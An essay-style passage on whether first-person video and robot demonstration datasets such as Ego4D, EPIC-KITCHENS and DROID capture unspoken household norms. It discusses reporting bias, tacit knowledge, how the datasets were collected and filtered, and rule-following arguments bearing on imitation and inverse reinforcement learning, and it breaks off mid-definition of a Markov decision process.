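# Whether first-person video and robot demonstrations carry unspoken practical norms

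## Norms, habits and values, and the data said to carry them

Practical norms are shared expectations about how to do everyday things, such as how to leave a stove, where to put the scissors after use, and who waits when two people meet in a narrow hallway. They mostly concern care, tidiness, courtesy and safety, and people follow and enforce many of them but seldom put them into words. Engineers now train robots on recordings of people doing ordinary tasks, and those recordings may contain some of these unspoken norms. Even if they do, a machine that learns from them may pick up only the conduct and not the reason for it.

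Suppose a cook wears a small camera on her forehead. The video shows a pan on the front burner with its handle sticking out past the edge of the stove. Before she answers the door, she reaches into the frame and turns the handle inward. This takes about a second, and she says nothing about it.

The video could look the same whatever her reason for turning the pan handle. She may be following a safety norm that her whole family keeps. She may have a two-year-old she wants to protect. She may do it out of habit, or only want to clear the space in front of the stove for a tray. Or the company that buys her footage may have sent her written instructions that mention pan handles.

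A *regularity* is a pattern in behaviour, whatever its cause. If the cook turns the handle on nineteen evenings out of twenty, any of the five explanations would predict that regularity. A *habit* is a regularity triggered by familiar cues, and it can outlast its reason. The cook may still turn the handle after the child has left home. A *value* is something a person cares about and acts to serve, so her behaviour changes when the situation calls for a different way of serving it. A cook who cares about the child's safety will turn the handle, but she will also move the knives, and she will deal with the kettle when that is the danger.

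Norms are harder to define because they depend on what other people think. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) reports broad agreement among social scientists that social norms are "often unspoken and informal" and concern behaviour that a group approves or disapproves of and backs with sanctions. Bicchieri's own account, set out in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), adds a condition about motive. A person follows a social norm when she prefers to conform *provided that* she believes two things about situations of that type. She believes that enough of the relevant group conforms (an empirical expectation), and that enough of the group expects her to conform and may punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person. The encyclopedia gives the example of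 a flatmate who will keep the shared bathroom clean as long as she believes the others do the same.

By that standard, many cooks who turn the handle are not following a social norm, because they would do it whatever anyone else did. The norm may still exist around them. A norm belongs to a group, while a habit or a value belongs to one person, and any of them can lead to the same movement. The reverse is also common. Bicchieri points out that someone may conform to a norm she does not value, simply because of what others expect. "Practical norm" is also a little wider than her "social norm". It covers norms whose breach leaves other people worse off, as well as conventions such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, where someone who deviates alone mostly harms herself.

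### What would separate the explanations

Changing one circumstance at a time would tell the five explanations apart, at least on paper.

| Why she turns the handle | What would make her stop | What follows if she leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety norm | Learning that people in this kitchen neither do it nor expect it | Someone reproaches her |
| Care for the child | The child is away and no other child visits | She worries, whether or not anyone saw |
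| Habit | New cues, such as an unfamiliar stove; the child's absence makes no difference | Probably nothing |
| Need for space | The tray goes somewhere else | The tray does not fit |
| Buyer's instruction | The recording ends or the instructions change | The buyer rejects the clip |

The most important evidence for a norm is conduct that changes when the reason for it changes, and disapproval when somebody breaks the norm. Observed behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a norm exists. The encyclopedia contrasts shared rules of fairness with the habit of brushing one's teeth each morning, which is just as regular but does not depend on expecting others to do the same.

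Neither test is conclusive, though. People learn norms through repetition, and Bicchieri describes the result as "default rules" that they apply automatically until conforming becomes too burdensome. A norm in daily use therefore works much like a habit. If the cook turns the handle on the one evening when she is alone in the house, she could be acting out of habit or following a norm she hasn't bothered to reconsider for so short a time. A longer change in circumstances, or one that made the norm harder to follow, would be needed to tell which.

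Disapproval can be just as hard to read. Not every social norm involves sanctions, as the encyclopedia notes, and a sanction works only if people recognise it as one. If the cook leaves the handle out and her husband reaches across to turn it, he may be rebuking her or he may want the room. Evidence of disapproval matters even more on a rival theory described in the encyclopedia, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood. They hold that a norm exists where a significant share of a group holds the relevant attitude and a significant share knows that the others hold it, and that people hold one another to account for norms but not for mere practices. On that theory, a remark from the husband would be stronger evidence of a norm than many silent turns of the handle.

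### Why people leave such things out of writing

Computer scientists met a version of this problem when they tried to extract common sense from text. They usually assumed that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme tested this assumption against things whose real frequency nobody disputes. They used counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006, and the output of KNEXT, a program that turns sentences into general claims. Almost a million of KNEXT's claims were that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 were that a person may have a spleen. In the web text, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "hugged" about 610,000. Gordon and Van Durme called the gap between the world and its description in text *reporting bias*.

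One of their comparisons involves something close to a practical norm. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about fifteen to one. People expect punctuality, so they mention its absence.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Listeners share most of a speaker's knowledge of the world, so the speaker leaves out what they can supply. People also prefer to talk about what interests others. Gordon and Van Durme think some knowledge is hardly ever stated because people have it before they have language or pick it up by handling things. One of their examples is that you can't grab something that is out of reach, which is why it helps to turn a pan handle away.

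Their counts concern body parts, events and outcomes, so extending the result to norms is a natural inference but still an inference. Two of their own hypotheses also limit it, namely that people report unsurprising things when they attach value to them and that the bias differs by genre. A norm that keeps toddlers from getting burned is more likely to be written down, for example in a safety leaflet, than the right way to hang a dishcloth. Text does hold some practical norms, but its coverage is probably patchy, and worst where the stakes are low.

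What people leave out can also show up indirectly. From "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", a reader can infer that dropped glasses often break, and Gordon and Van Durme recommend mining text for such disappointed expectations, along with presuppositions and denials. Complaints should reveal norms in the same way. "You left the handle sticking out again" implies a rule without stating it, and also conveys disapproval. If so, writing and video may have opposite gaps, because people write about breaches and the arguments that follow, while a camera in an ordinary kitchen mostly records people complying.

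### What people could say and what they cannot

Leaving something unsaid because it is obvious is different from being unable to say it. The standard source for the second idea is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began from "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist who knows how to keep her balance may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she does it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a broader version of the point from one of Polanyi's later books: "we can know more than we can tell."

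Polanyi argues that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up. Motion studies can identify some of those particulars, but a performer who turned her full attention to them would be unable to keep performing, and a pupil who learned them separately would still have to discover how to combine them. Likewise, a pupil who is taught by example has to work out for himself what the examples are examples of.

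He also gave the example of recognising faces. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated when he was shown photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only from a film of Gold walking about. In that case, the film carried something that the photographs did not.

Unlike the skill of riding a bicycle, the norm about pan handles is easy to put into words: "turn the handle in so nobody knocks it". The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the phrase "tacit knowledge" had run several things together, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he divides it into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize that another person needs telling. He calls the second case "mismatched saliences". *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bike. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society,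 and a person draws on it by living there. Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but he sees no way, given what is known now, to do so for the collective kind.

Cycling involves both somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Chicago Reference's description of Collins's book classes staying upright as somatic and finding one's way through traffic as collective. Collins similarly argues that a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but that judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on standards the baker shares with other people.

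The pan handle example also mixes relational, somatic and collective knowledge. The rule is relational, since the cook would state it if a guest asked. The small turn of the wrist that moves a heavy pan without spilling the oil is somatic. Knowing when the rule lapses, or when reaching past somebody to turn their handle is helpful or rude, looks collective. Most norms of courtesy are largely collective. Setman and Kelly (2020) give the example of how close to stand to someone while talking to them, a rule that shapes behaviour without anyone having to codify it. The difference matters for robots because an engineer can write down a relational norm once she notices it is missing, but no finite list of rules is likely to exhaust a collective one.

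### The recordings and the learners

*Egocentric*, or first-person, video comes from a camera worn by the person acting, usually on the head or chest. It shows roughly what she faces and what her hands do. Ego4D is a large public collection of such video. A *teleoperation log* comes from a robot that a person steers remotely, for example with hand controllers. Software saves the robot's sensor readings and the operator's command at each moment. The log therefore contains actions in a form that a robot can execute, whereas with video of a human hand, somebody has to estimate the movements from the pictures.

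*Imitation learning* takes in pairs of observations and actions and puts out a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what the robot currently observes. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the program adjusts the policy π until it gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did:

maximise Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at time t and aₜ is the demonstrator's action. Nothing in that sum stands for a reason. If the demonstrators turned the handle inward, a policy that does so in similar scenes scores well. Toddlers enter into it only if a visible toddler made a difference to what the demonstrators did.

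*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, usually with a model of what each action leads to. The reward function is a numerical score over states or actions that would make the behaviour a sensible choice. The textbook version looks for a reward R under which the demonstrated behaviour earns at least as much total expected reward as any alternative open to the demonstrator. A planner can then maximise R in a new setting. This raises the hope of recovering the demonstrator's reasons, because a robot could use a good reward function to decide what to do with a kettle when every demonstration involved a pan.

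But a score can be superficial too. Suppose one reward function deducts a point whenever a handle sticks out, and another deducts a point whenever a child could reach something hot. In a home with a toddler and one pan on the stove, turning the handle is the best move under both, so we can't choose between them from the footage. They favor different actions when the child is away, or when the hot thing is an iron. Theorists call this problem *underdetermination* and have proved that it is general.

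### The two questions

The argument that recordings carry practical norms starts from the fact that reporting bias affects what people say about their actions. A cook describing her work selects what is interesting or new, but she doesn't filter her hand movements that way. She turns the pan handle inward even on dull evenings, and the camera records it.

Collins's best-known fieldwork supports this. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type that American groups already had working. Everyone who succeeded had got something essential through personal contact, and no one succeeded from written sources alone. For example, a particular electrical lead had to be short, a requirement that was missing from the instructions. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but they met the requirement by copying existing designs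 with short leads.

One objection to extending this to norms is that many of them forbid things. Bicchieri observes that people have absorbed some prohibitions so thoroughly that they notice their force only when someone breaks them, and she does not expect such norms to correlate with observable behaviour. Her example is gratuitous harm, and a household example is the norm against reading a flatmate's post. Hours of video in which nobody reads it look just like hours in which no post came. A norm can also shape behaviour that looks nothing like compliance. The encyclopedia cites a study of the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone to avoid being obliged to share their catch. A film of a man hunting alone would be evidence of a sharing norm only to a viewer who already knew about the norm. The case that video and robot demonstrations carry norms is therefore strongest for norms that require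 a visible act, such as turning the handle.

The laser story counts against the claim that robots can recover norms from demonstrations. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the short leads were hardly a case of knowledge, since they were a by-product of copying and nobody involved seems to have known anything about them. Similarly, a robot that turns pan handles because its demonstrators did would hardly know the norm, though it would do the right thing as long as its kitchens resembled theirs.

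There is still a serious argument that machines could do better. People's reasons for acting vary from home to home and from day to day, and what they do for those reasons should vary too. Across thousands of kitchens, some with small children and some without, a learner could in principle see in which circumstances people turn the handles. It could also start from a model trained on text that includes the complaints and the safety leaflets. In *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a survey of humanoid robotics, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) call it a deeper question how a robot might learn "the intentions (source) behind human actions" instead of replicating the motions. They report the hypothesis that foundation models, the large models trained on internet data, could supply that understanding because they can interpret the meaning of a scene and a task.

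It is a hypothesis, and it depends on having the right footage. If every clip in a collection shows an adult alone, doing an assigned task at a tidy stove, the collection will include neither the child, whose presence could make a difference, nor the husband's remark.

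## How first-person video and robot demonstrations are collected, and what is left out

Before recording begins, the organisers decide whom to recruit, what to ask for and what to delete. These decisions largely determine whether the footage shows, for example, a toddler near the stove or a husband reaching for the pan handle. The academic teams publish many of these decisions, so readers can judge which practical norms had a fair chance of appearing in the footage.

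Six public collections show how much the choices vary, and four of them consist of first-person video. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) covers daily life, from cooking and shopping to commuting and paid work. *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023), by many of the same researchers, covers skilled activities such as dance and bicycle repair. *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2018) introduced EPIC-KITCHENS, which covers what people do in their own kitchens. *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues) does the same with fewer people and much more detailed annotation.

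The other two contain robot data. For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) had people steer a robot arm through everyday tasks in homes, offices and laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pools robot datasets from many institutions, with runs from 22 kinds of robot.

| Collection | People | Amount | How free they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 931 wearers in 9 countries | 3,670 hours | Mostly unscripted; 400 hours in staged rooms |
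| EPIC-KITCHENS | 32 volunteers in 4 cities | 55 hours | Unscripted, alone, in their own kitchens |
| HD-EPIC | 9 people | 41 hours | Unscripted, in their own kitchens |
| Ego-Exo4D | 740 wearers in 13 cities | 1,286 hours, counting every camera angle | One of 43 set activities |
| DROID | 50 operators at 13 institutions | 350 hours | A task drawn at random from the operator's own list |
| Open X-Embodiment | 21 institutions | Over 1 million runs | Varies with the source dataset |

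### What the organisers asked for

For Ego4D, Grauman and colleagues consulted a US government survey of how people spend their time, then sought a compromise between directing the wearers and giving them no guidance. Teams recruited people whose ordinary days would cover a range of activities and asked them to wear the camera for one to ten hours at a time. Procedures varied by site. The University of Bristol posted cameras to participants and asked each for at least two hours across four kinds of activity, preferably things they did anyway. It capped driving at 30 minutes and cooking at an hour and a half. In Tokyo, 40 people cooked at home without a script, and 41 others did handicrafts in a laboratory. Organisers in Saudi Arabia had participants choose from a list of activities, and showed them examples of valid and invalid recordings first.

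Facebook's recordings were the most staged. Its researchers set up a grocery, a clothing shop and four apartments inside their own laboratories, where 206 paid participants shopped, cooked and dealt with fake bills "as naturally as possible". These sessions make up about 11 percent of Ego4D. Participants in a mock apartment may well close the cupboards after using them, but they won't have to live with the mess if they don't.

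Damen and colleagues gave their EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers much less direction. They asked the volunteers to record every visit to the kitchen for three consecutive days, starting just before they went in. The volunteers had to be alone and remove anything that would identify them, such as portraits and mirrors. Perrett and colleagues kept the three-day rule but also had participants weigh their ingredients and log them in a nutrition app, so participants made some of the recorded movements only because of the study.

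Ego-Exo4D's recordings fall between free and scripted activity. Nobody told the participants how to move, but they came to perform a particular recipe, drill or repair, and the average take lasts 2.6 minutes. Grauman and colleagues gave priority to experts because they were likely to work "without mistakes or distractions". This suits the study of skill but is a drawback for the study of norms, because interruptions often prompt people to take precautions. The cook in the first example turned the pan handle because somebody was at the door.

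After filming, the teams behind most of Ego4D looked for faces, number plates, phone screens and addresses and blurred what they found. Bristol's reviewers had to do this for 36 percent of their videos, and Carnegie Mellon put the manual work at 780 hours for every 500 hours of video. Camera wearers could also review their own footage and cut parts of it. Ego-Exo4D needed almost no blurring because its organisers mostly filmed in closed settings without passers-by. For HD-EPIC, Perrett and colleagues deleted the video of the wearers' eyes but kept the record of their gaze direction.

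### What the coaches' commentary adds

Disapproval is one of the better signs that a norm exists, and silent footage of a person working alone contains none. Ego-Exo4D supplies a version of it through expert criticism. Grauman and colleagues recruited 52 coaches and teachers, separate from the people on film, to comment on the videos. Each coach watched a take through, then replayed it, stopping about seven times a minute to say what worked, what didn't and why. They could also draw on the picture, and they scored each performance from 1 to 10. Two to five coaches reviewed each video, and together they made 117,812 comments.

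One coach remarks that a dancer has rotated her hand inward a little and that her palm should face the ground. Without this comment, a viewer who doesn't know the dance would see the angle of her palm but couldn't tell that anyone expected a different one. Coaches also explain how a movement affected the result, which is closer to a reason than anything visible in the video.

The coaches' comments were about skill, though. They may include norms of safety and care for tools, since a professional cook might object to a knife left hanging over the edge of a board. They would rarely address courtesy, because the participants performed alone. The coaches all lived in the United States while the takes came from six countries, so where kitchen customs differ, the comments may reflect American ones. The coaches were also strangers commenting after the event, so nobody in the video heard their disapproval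 or changed course because of it, as one flatmate might in response to another.

In about a tenth of the takes in Ego-Exo4D, participants explained what they were doing and why as they worked. Grauman and colleagues expected them to work more slowly while explaining, and kept the number of these takes low so that most of the footage would show people working without pauses.

### Steering a robot in somebody else's kitchen

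A DROID session starts when the collector wheels the robot to a new spot. Khazatsky and colleagues encouraged collectors to pick places with many objects and "a healthy amount of clutter". The collector sets up the cameras and enters every task she thinks the robot could do there. For each recording, the software picks one of those tasks at random, so that she doesn't mostly choose easy ones. It also occasionally prompts her to change the lighting, shift the robot's base, or add and remove objects. After up to 100 recordings, or roughly 20 minutes of robot activity, she moves on. The successful recordings average about 17 seconds.

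DROID's operators move a robot arm with the handheld controllers of a virtual-reality headset. The controllers set the position and angle of a single gripper and how far it opens, and the software logs these values 15 times a second. The log can therefore show an operator closing a drawer, putting a cup down slowly, or taking the long way round a glass. With only one gripper, she cannot steady a pot while lifting its lid. She also cannot step back to let somebody through, because the controllers do not move the desk on which the arm stands. The recorded data include no sound, so a spoken warning that the pan is hot would be lost. The absence of such behavior from DROID is therefore no evidence about the operators' manners.

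The interface may also produce behavior that seems to follow a norm. An operator might move a robot arm slowly toward a wine glass out of care for the glass, or because it is hard to judge distance while controlling the arm.

Fifty collectors worked in 52 buildings. Some of these may have been their own homes (one of the evaluation tasks took place in an author's kitchen), but a person who records at a counter for 20 minutes and then leaves has little reason to learn where the household keeps its scissors. If the prompt tells her to put them in a drawer, any drawer within reach will do. The recording would then show her tidying up, but not what that household considers tidy.

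An evaluation task called Cook Lentils shows how a task specification can leave out a norm. The robot has to take the lid off a pan, pour in lentils and turn on the stove, and the evaluators counted a run as a success once it had done all three. This is a reasonable test of manipulation, but the task never requires the demonstrator to watch the stove or turn it off. The demonstrators followed the specification fifty times, giving the robot fifty examples of turning on a stove.

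DROID labels each run with an identifier for the collector and the name of the building. A researcher looking for norms could use these labels to check whether a regularity, such as closing drawers that were open at the start, is found in one operator's runs, among the people at one site, or in nearly everybody's runs. A regularity limited to one operator would point to a habit, while one shared by nearly everybody would at least be consistent with a norm.

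Open X-Embodiment has no single collection protocol because it pools datasets that were collected separately. Khazatsky and colleagues count 311 scenes in it and 564 in DROID, and say it includes most of the earlier datasets they compare. Several of those earlier datasets came partly or wholly from scripted robot motions. If the pool includes these scripted runs, any regularity in them comes from a program rather than from a human demonstrator following a norm.

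### Filming chores for pay

Companies now collect far more than the universities did. Yang reported for CNN in April 2026 (*How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*) that Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries. That is over 40 times as much video as all of Ego4D contains. Each contributor gets a head mount, filming instructions and a list of tasks such as cooking, cleaning, gardening and pet care. Micro1 expects contributors to alternate between assignments and send at least ten hours a week. It also encourages them to experiment and tells them to record anything they would like a robot to do for them.

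Arian Sadeghi, who runs robotics data at Micro1, said that even this was nowhere near enough. "We haven't even gotten to human interactions," he told Yang. "This is just simple household chores." His remark implies that Micro1, which has the most footage of any company in her report, has yet to start on courtesy.

Buyers also select footage by quality and country. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, found only about half of the submitted footage usable. Nine in ten of his customers are in the United States, and some pay more for footage from American homes, where wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam. He said Indian kitchens and brooms differ a good deal from American ones. The norms for using them presumably differ too. The price difference gives collectors a reason to favour whichever homes the robots will enter first.

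The market extends to workplaces. In October, *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026), a report for NPR, described factory workers in India who were asked to film their work with GoPro cameras, ultimately to train robots to take over. Workers' beliefs about the purpose of the footage could affect what they do on camera. They may follow posted safety rules more closely than usual if they think the footage is for management, or not show their best work if they think they will lose their jobs because of it.

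### Six filters and the norms they affect

The instructions, exclusions and edits described so far are documented, but their effect on the norms in the footage is mostly inferred, because measuring it would require comparing the footage with unfiltered life.

**Task lists.** People who work from a list record what is on it. Tidying probably suffers most, because people do so much of it after or between tasks, such as putting the scissors back or wiping the counter. A clip of someone chopping vegetables can end with the peelings still on the board and still meet the buyer's requirements. A precaution that is part of the task, such as closing the oven door, is more likely to be recorded than one people take as they leave the room. Lists can also produce unnecessary tidying. A contributor with ten hours to fill and "clean the kitchen" on her list may wipe a counter that is already clean, so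 the collection includes plenty of wiping without the dirt that would explain it.

Damen and colleagues had people describe their actions only after they had finished recording, so that talking wouldn't disturb their cooking. The camera itself may still have affected their behaviour. People who know that strangers will watch are probably more careful and tidy than usual. Someone who normally tastes the soup with the stirring spoon may fetch a clean one. If so, the footage overstates how well people keep norms of hygiene, safety and order. A volunteer may forget the camera over three days of breakfasts, but a paid contributor has more reason to remember it because a reviewer may reject her clip.

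Several collections explicitly focus on solitary work. EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers had to be alone, Ego-Exo4D concentrates on single-person activities, and DROID's protocol treats it as a mistake if the operator enters the picture. Such recordings can hardly show norms of courtesy, such as waiting for someone to pass or handing over a knife handle first. They also leave out the other people whom safety norms protect, and the bystanders who might object when someone breaks a norm of any kind.

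Ego4D is the main exception. Its teams filmed families and friends eating together, people at the hairdresser's and groups putting up a tent. But at five sites, the organisers asked participants to do social activities such as games to ensure there was enough conversation. Players take turns in board games because the rules require it, so this footage is weak evidence of unspoken norms such as who goes first in a hallway.

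In Ego4D, participants agreed to leave faces unblurred in 612 of the 3,670 hours, and nearly a third of the collection is silent, with sound for only 2,535 hours. Researchers at Indiana University also asked participants to avoid filming outsiders and saying surnames. Hands and objects stay in the picture, so most evidence of norms about tidiness and care for things should remain. Much more of the evidence about courtesy is missing. Where faces are blurred and there is no sound, a viewer can still see one person stop to let another through, but not the "sorry", the thanks or the annoyed look, which would provide most of the evidence that anybody expected the person to wait. Participants' right to cut their own footage may have a similar effect if they remove moments in which they behaved badly.

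DROID's collectors marked roughly 16,000 runs, about one in six, as unsuccessful. Khazatsky and colleagues released these runs but did not train their own policies on them. Later users of the dataset have excluded more. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a robot-control model, used only successful DROID episodes and filtered them to keep stretches of continuous movement at least one second long. *The Matrix* (2024), which presents a system for generating video, dropped scenes its makers considered too complex and runs in which the arm failed to follow its intended path.

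Some household norms apply only when something goes wrong. People sweep up broken glass before anyone walks on it, mop up spilled milk and tell the owner if a cup is broken. A collection of successful demonstrations will contain little of this behavior. A success label also covers only the task, so a run that scrapes a cup along the wall before putting it on the shelf could still be labeled a success.

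Cutting idle time could also remove evidence of norms about waiting. A person who holds still while someone reaches across the counter produces idle frames, as does a person deciding what to do next. The filter probably removed few polite pauses from DROID, since there was seldom anyone to wait for. The same filter could remove much of the little courtesy recorded in video from a shared kitchen.

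Most of these videos get their labels from text descriptions, and the teams documented what those descriptions leave out. The EPIC-KITCHENS instructions called for verb-object pairs such as "wash carrot", and the average phrase was 2.8 words long. Damen and colleagues noticed that people mentioned opening things more often than closing them, because by the time they closed something their attention had moved on to the next goal. In one extract they print, a person opens the fridge, takes the milk, puts it down, opens a cupboard, takes a bowl and opens a drawer. The narration doesn't mention closing the fridge or the cupboard, though the person presumably closed both at some point. Gordon and Van Durme found the same reporting bias in web text. The EPIC-KITCHENS team tested models only on narrated actions, so a model that overlooked the closing of doors would score higher than it should.

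For Ego4D, outside annotators wrote a sentence for each action, as if describing the video to a friend on the phone. When annotators later wrote questions about the footage, the instructions ruled out any that required guessing at motives, so that the answers could be checked. They could ask what a visitor had left on the porch but not why he had left it. The captions can also leave reasons out, as when "adjusts the pan" doesn't explain why the cook adjusted it. The video is intact, but these omissions make reasons harder to recover (the second question) for any learner that relies on the captions.

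HD-EPIC shows that narrators will give reasons when asked. Perrett and colleagues asked participants to describe what they did, how and why, and found a reason in 11,540 of about 59,000 narrations, or roughly one in five. In the example they print, a participant turns a salt container to line up its lid with the opening, a mechanical purpose that involves no norm. The total includes both such purposes and considerate ones, so it is only an upper limit on how many narrations state a norm outright.

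### What unscripted footage still catches

The best case for first-person video rests on the recordings made with the fewest instructions. Damen and colleagues argue that people who follow a script go through the steps in order, whereas people in their own kitchens search for things, change their minds, meet surprises and wash a few dishes in the middle of cooking. Their printed extracts support this in a small way. Without being asked, one participant stirs the potatoes, puts down the spatula and turns down the hob before picking up a pan, and another ties up a rubbish bag and then ties it again.

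Turning off a running tap is also labelled without a reason. *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2020) uses closing a tap as its example of an action that a model can easily confuse with its opposite, because the two differ only in the order of events.

Small precautions show up even more clearly in HD-EPIC. Its annotators marked every movement of an object, including slight shifts and pushes, so a pan nudged away from the edge would count. Parts of Ego4D show more about some norms of courtesy than the kitchen footage does. The University of Minnesota's ethics board allowed its team to film bystanders, without asking each of them, in shops, in parks and at concerts, where strangers queue and make way for one another. Filming in more than one country also helps, because norms specific to one country can't show up in film from another. The team in Kigali tried to film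 tasks as people in Rwanda usually do them, including laundry by hand.

This argument is strongest for norms of tidiness, care and safety that people follow with their hands. It is weak for norms of courtesy inside the home, and it applies less to paid footage in which contributors work through a list of tasks.

The statistics published with these collections don't show how common norm-guided acts are. They cover hours, scenes, verbs, nouns and object movements, but not how often people did something because of a norm. Some verb counts come close, such as those for closing and turning off in HD-EPIC. But the number of times people closed a cupboard means little unless we also know how often they could have left one open.

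HD-EPIC comes closest to allowing such a calculation. Perrett and colleagues built a digital model of each kitchen, linked the opening and closing of cupboards and drawers to it, and recorded where people picked objects up and put them down. A researcher could use these records to work out how often the nine participants closed the cupboard or returned the salt to its place. Those rates would not establish what anyone else in the nine households expected.

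## Theory: whether conduct alone can fix the norm or value behind it

If HD-EPIC covered years instead of three days, a researcher could know the regularities in its nine kitchens about as well as anyone could. Philosophers and computer scientists have separately asked whether such a record would be enough to identify the norm or value behind the conduct. They mostly think it would not, unless it includes particular kinds of events or the researcher adds outside assumptions.

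### Why a norm is not a regularity

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the best-known version of the philosophical argument, developing Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both functions, so they can't show that 125 is the answer she ought to give.

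Applied to the cook and her pan handle, the argument goes like this:

1. Any record of conduct is finite. The cook has turned the handle inward on, say, 400 evenings.
2. Many rules fit a finite record. "Turn the handle in" fits those evenings, but so does "turn the handle in until the child's fifth birthday".
3. The rules disagree about evenings outside the record. A norm has to settle at least some of those, because it separates right from wrong conduct in cases nobody has met yet.
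4. The record therefore doesn't determine which rule is the norm, and the norm can't be the same thing as the regularity.

One reply is to count what the cook *would* do as well as what she has done. If she would still turn the handle in after the child's birthday, that excludes the rule that mentions the birthday. Kripke answers that people are also disposed to make mistakes. For example, the cook leaves the handle out when she is exhausted. A norm has to be something she can violate, but a rule that only described her dispositions would be "turn the handle in unless exhausted", and by that rule she has made no mistake.

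Robert Brandom turned this into a general objection in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He calls the view that norms are regularities "regularism" and objects that it allows gerrymandering: a theorist can redraw the regularity so that any act conforms to it or breaks it, just as a politician can redraw a voting district to include or exclude a street. Brandom also rejects the opposite view, that all norms are explicit rules. People can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so they would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. Some norms must therefore exist in what people do before anyone states them. On this point he agrees with those who look for unspoken norms in video.

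Many philosophers reject Kripke's sceptical conclusion that no fact about the cook settles which rule she follows. The argument about footage depends only on the weaker claim that her past conduct doesn't settle it. The viewer supplies the preference for ordinary rules over ones like "quus", which nobody takes seriously. But some rival rules are sensible, such as one that lets the cook stop worrying about pan handles once a child turns five.

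### Whether people who act alike share anything

Stephen Turner's *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) questions whether people in a group behave alike because they have all absorbed the same practice or tradition, as social theorists often claim. Turner asks how the same hidden thing could get from one person into another. A newcomer sees only what others do. She forms her habits from that and from the corrections she happens to receive, so her habits may differ from her neighbour's even if the two behave identically.

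This affects how to read regularities in a dataset such as DROID. Even if nearly all the operators closed the drawers they found open, one might do it because her mother shouted about open drawers, and another because he once walked into one. On Turner's view, they may share nothing beyond the behavior itself.

Turner's argument is strongest against theories that require everyone to share an identical hidden object. Bicchieri's theory requires only roughly matching expectations, which people can align publicly by complaining and hearing others complain. Two operators with unrelated habits could both come to expect their colleagues to close drawers. Closing drawers would then be a norm, and the evidence for it would be the operators' expectations rather than the number of drawers they close.

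### What a recording would have to contain

Brandom's own answer is that norms show in how people treat performances as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community without language whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. They beat anyone who goes in without one. In another version they bar the offender from a festival, so that the penalty is itself a change in what he may do. In both versions an observer could learn something from the beating or the exclusion that she could not learn from watching people carry leaves. (Young children protest at breaches too, as experiments on norm learning have found.)

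For the pan handle, the recording would need to show an evening when the cook forgot to turn the handle inward, and someone else in the room noticed and reacted differently from how he reacts when it is in. It would also need some sign that he was correcting the cook and not just making room for a tray. For instance, he might turn the handle when he didn't need the space, or she might apologise.

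Such moments are probably rare. If the cook forgets one evening in twenty, her husband is in the kitchen on a fifth of those evenings, and he says something half the time, a camera would record one rebuke about every 200 evenings. The EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers filmed alone for three days.

Even a collection full of rebukes would not quite fix the norm, because people can be wrong to rebuke someone. If the husband complains on a night when the children are away, a visiting grandmother may tell him to stop fussing. A theory that identified the norm with a regularity in *rebukes* would therefore face the gerrymandering problem again. Brandom accepts this and thinks people's assessments are themselves subject to further norms, so that it is "norms all the way down". In practice, the grandmother's remark would still be very useful to a viewer, since it shows roughly when the household thinks the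 norm stops applying.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of the same difficulty. It begins with a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of someone who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it has six parts, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ):

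- S is the set of states, such as "handle in" and "handle out", and A is the set of actions.
- τ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and μ₀ gives the probabilities for the starting state.
- R gives a reward for each step from one state to the next.
- γ is the discount rate, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person wants a high expected total of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Q(s, a) is the total she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Under *plain optimality*, she always takes an action with the highest Q.

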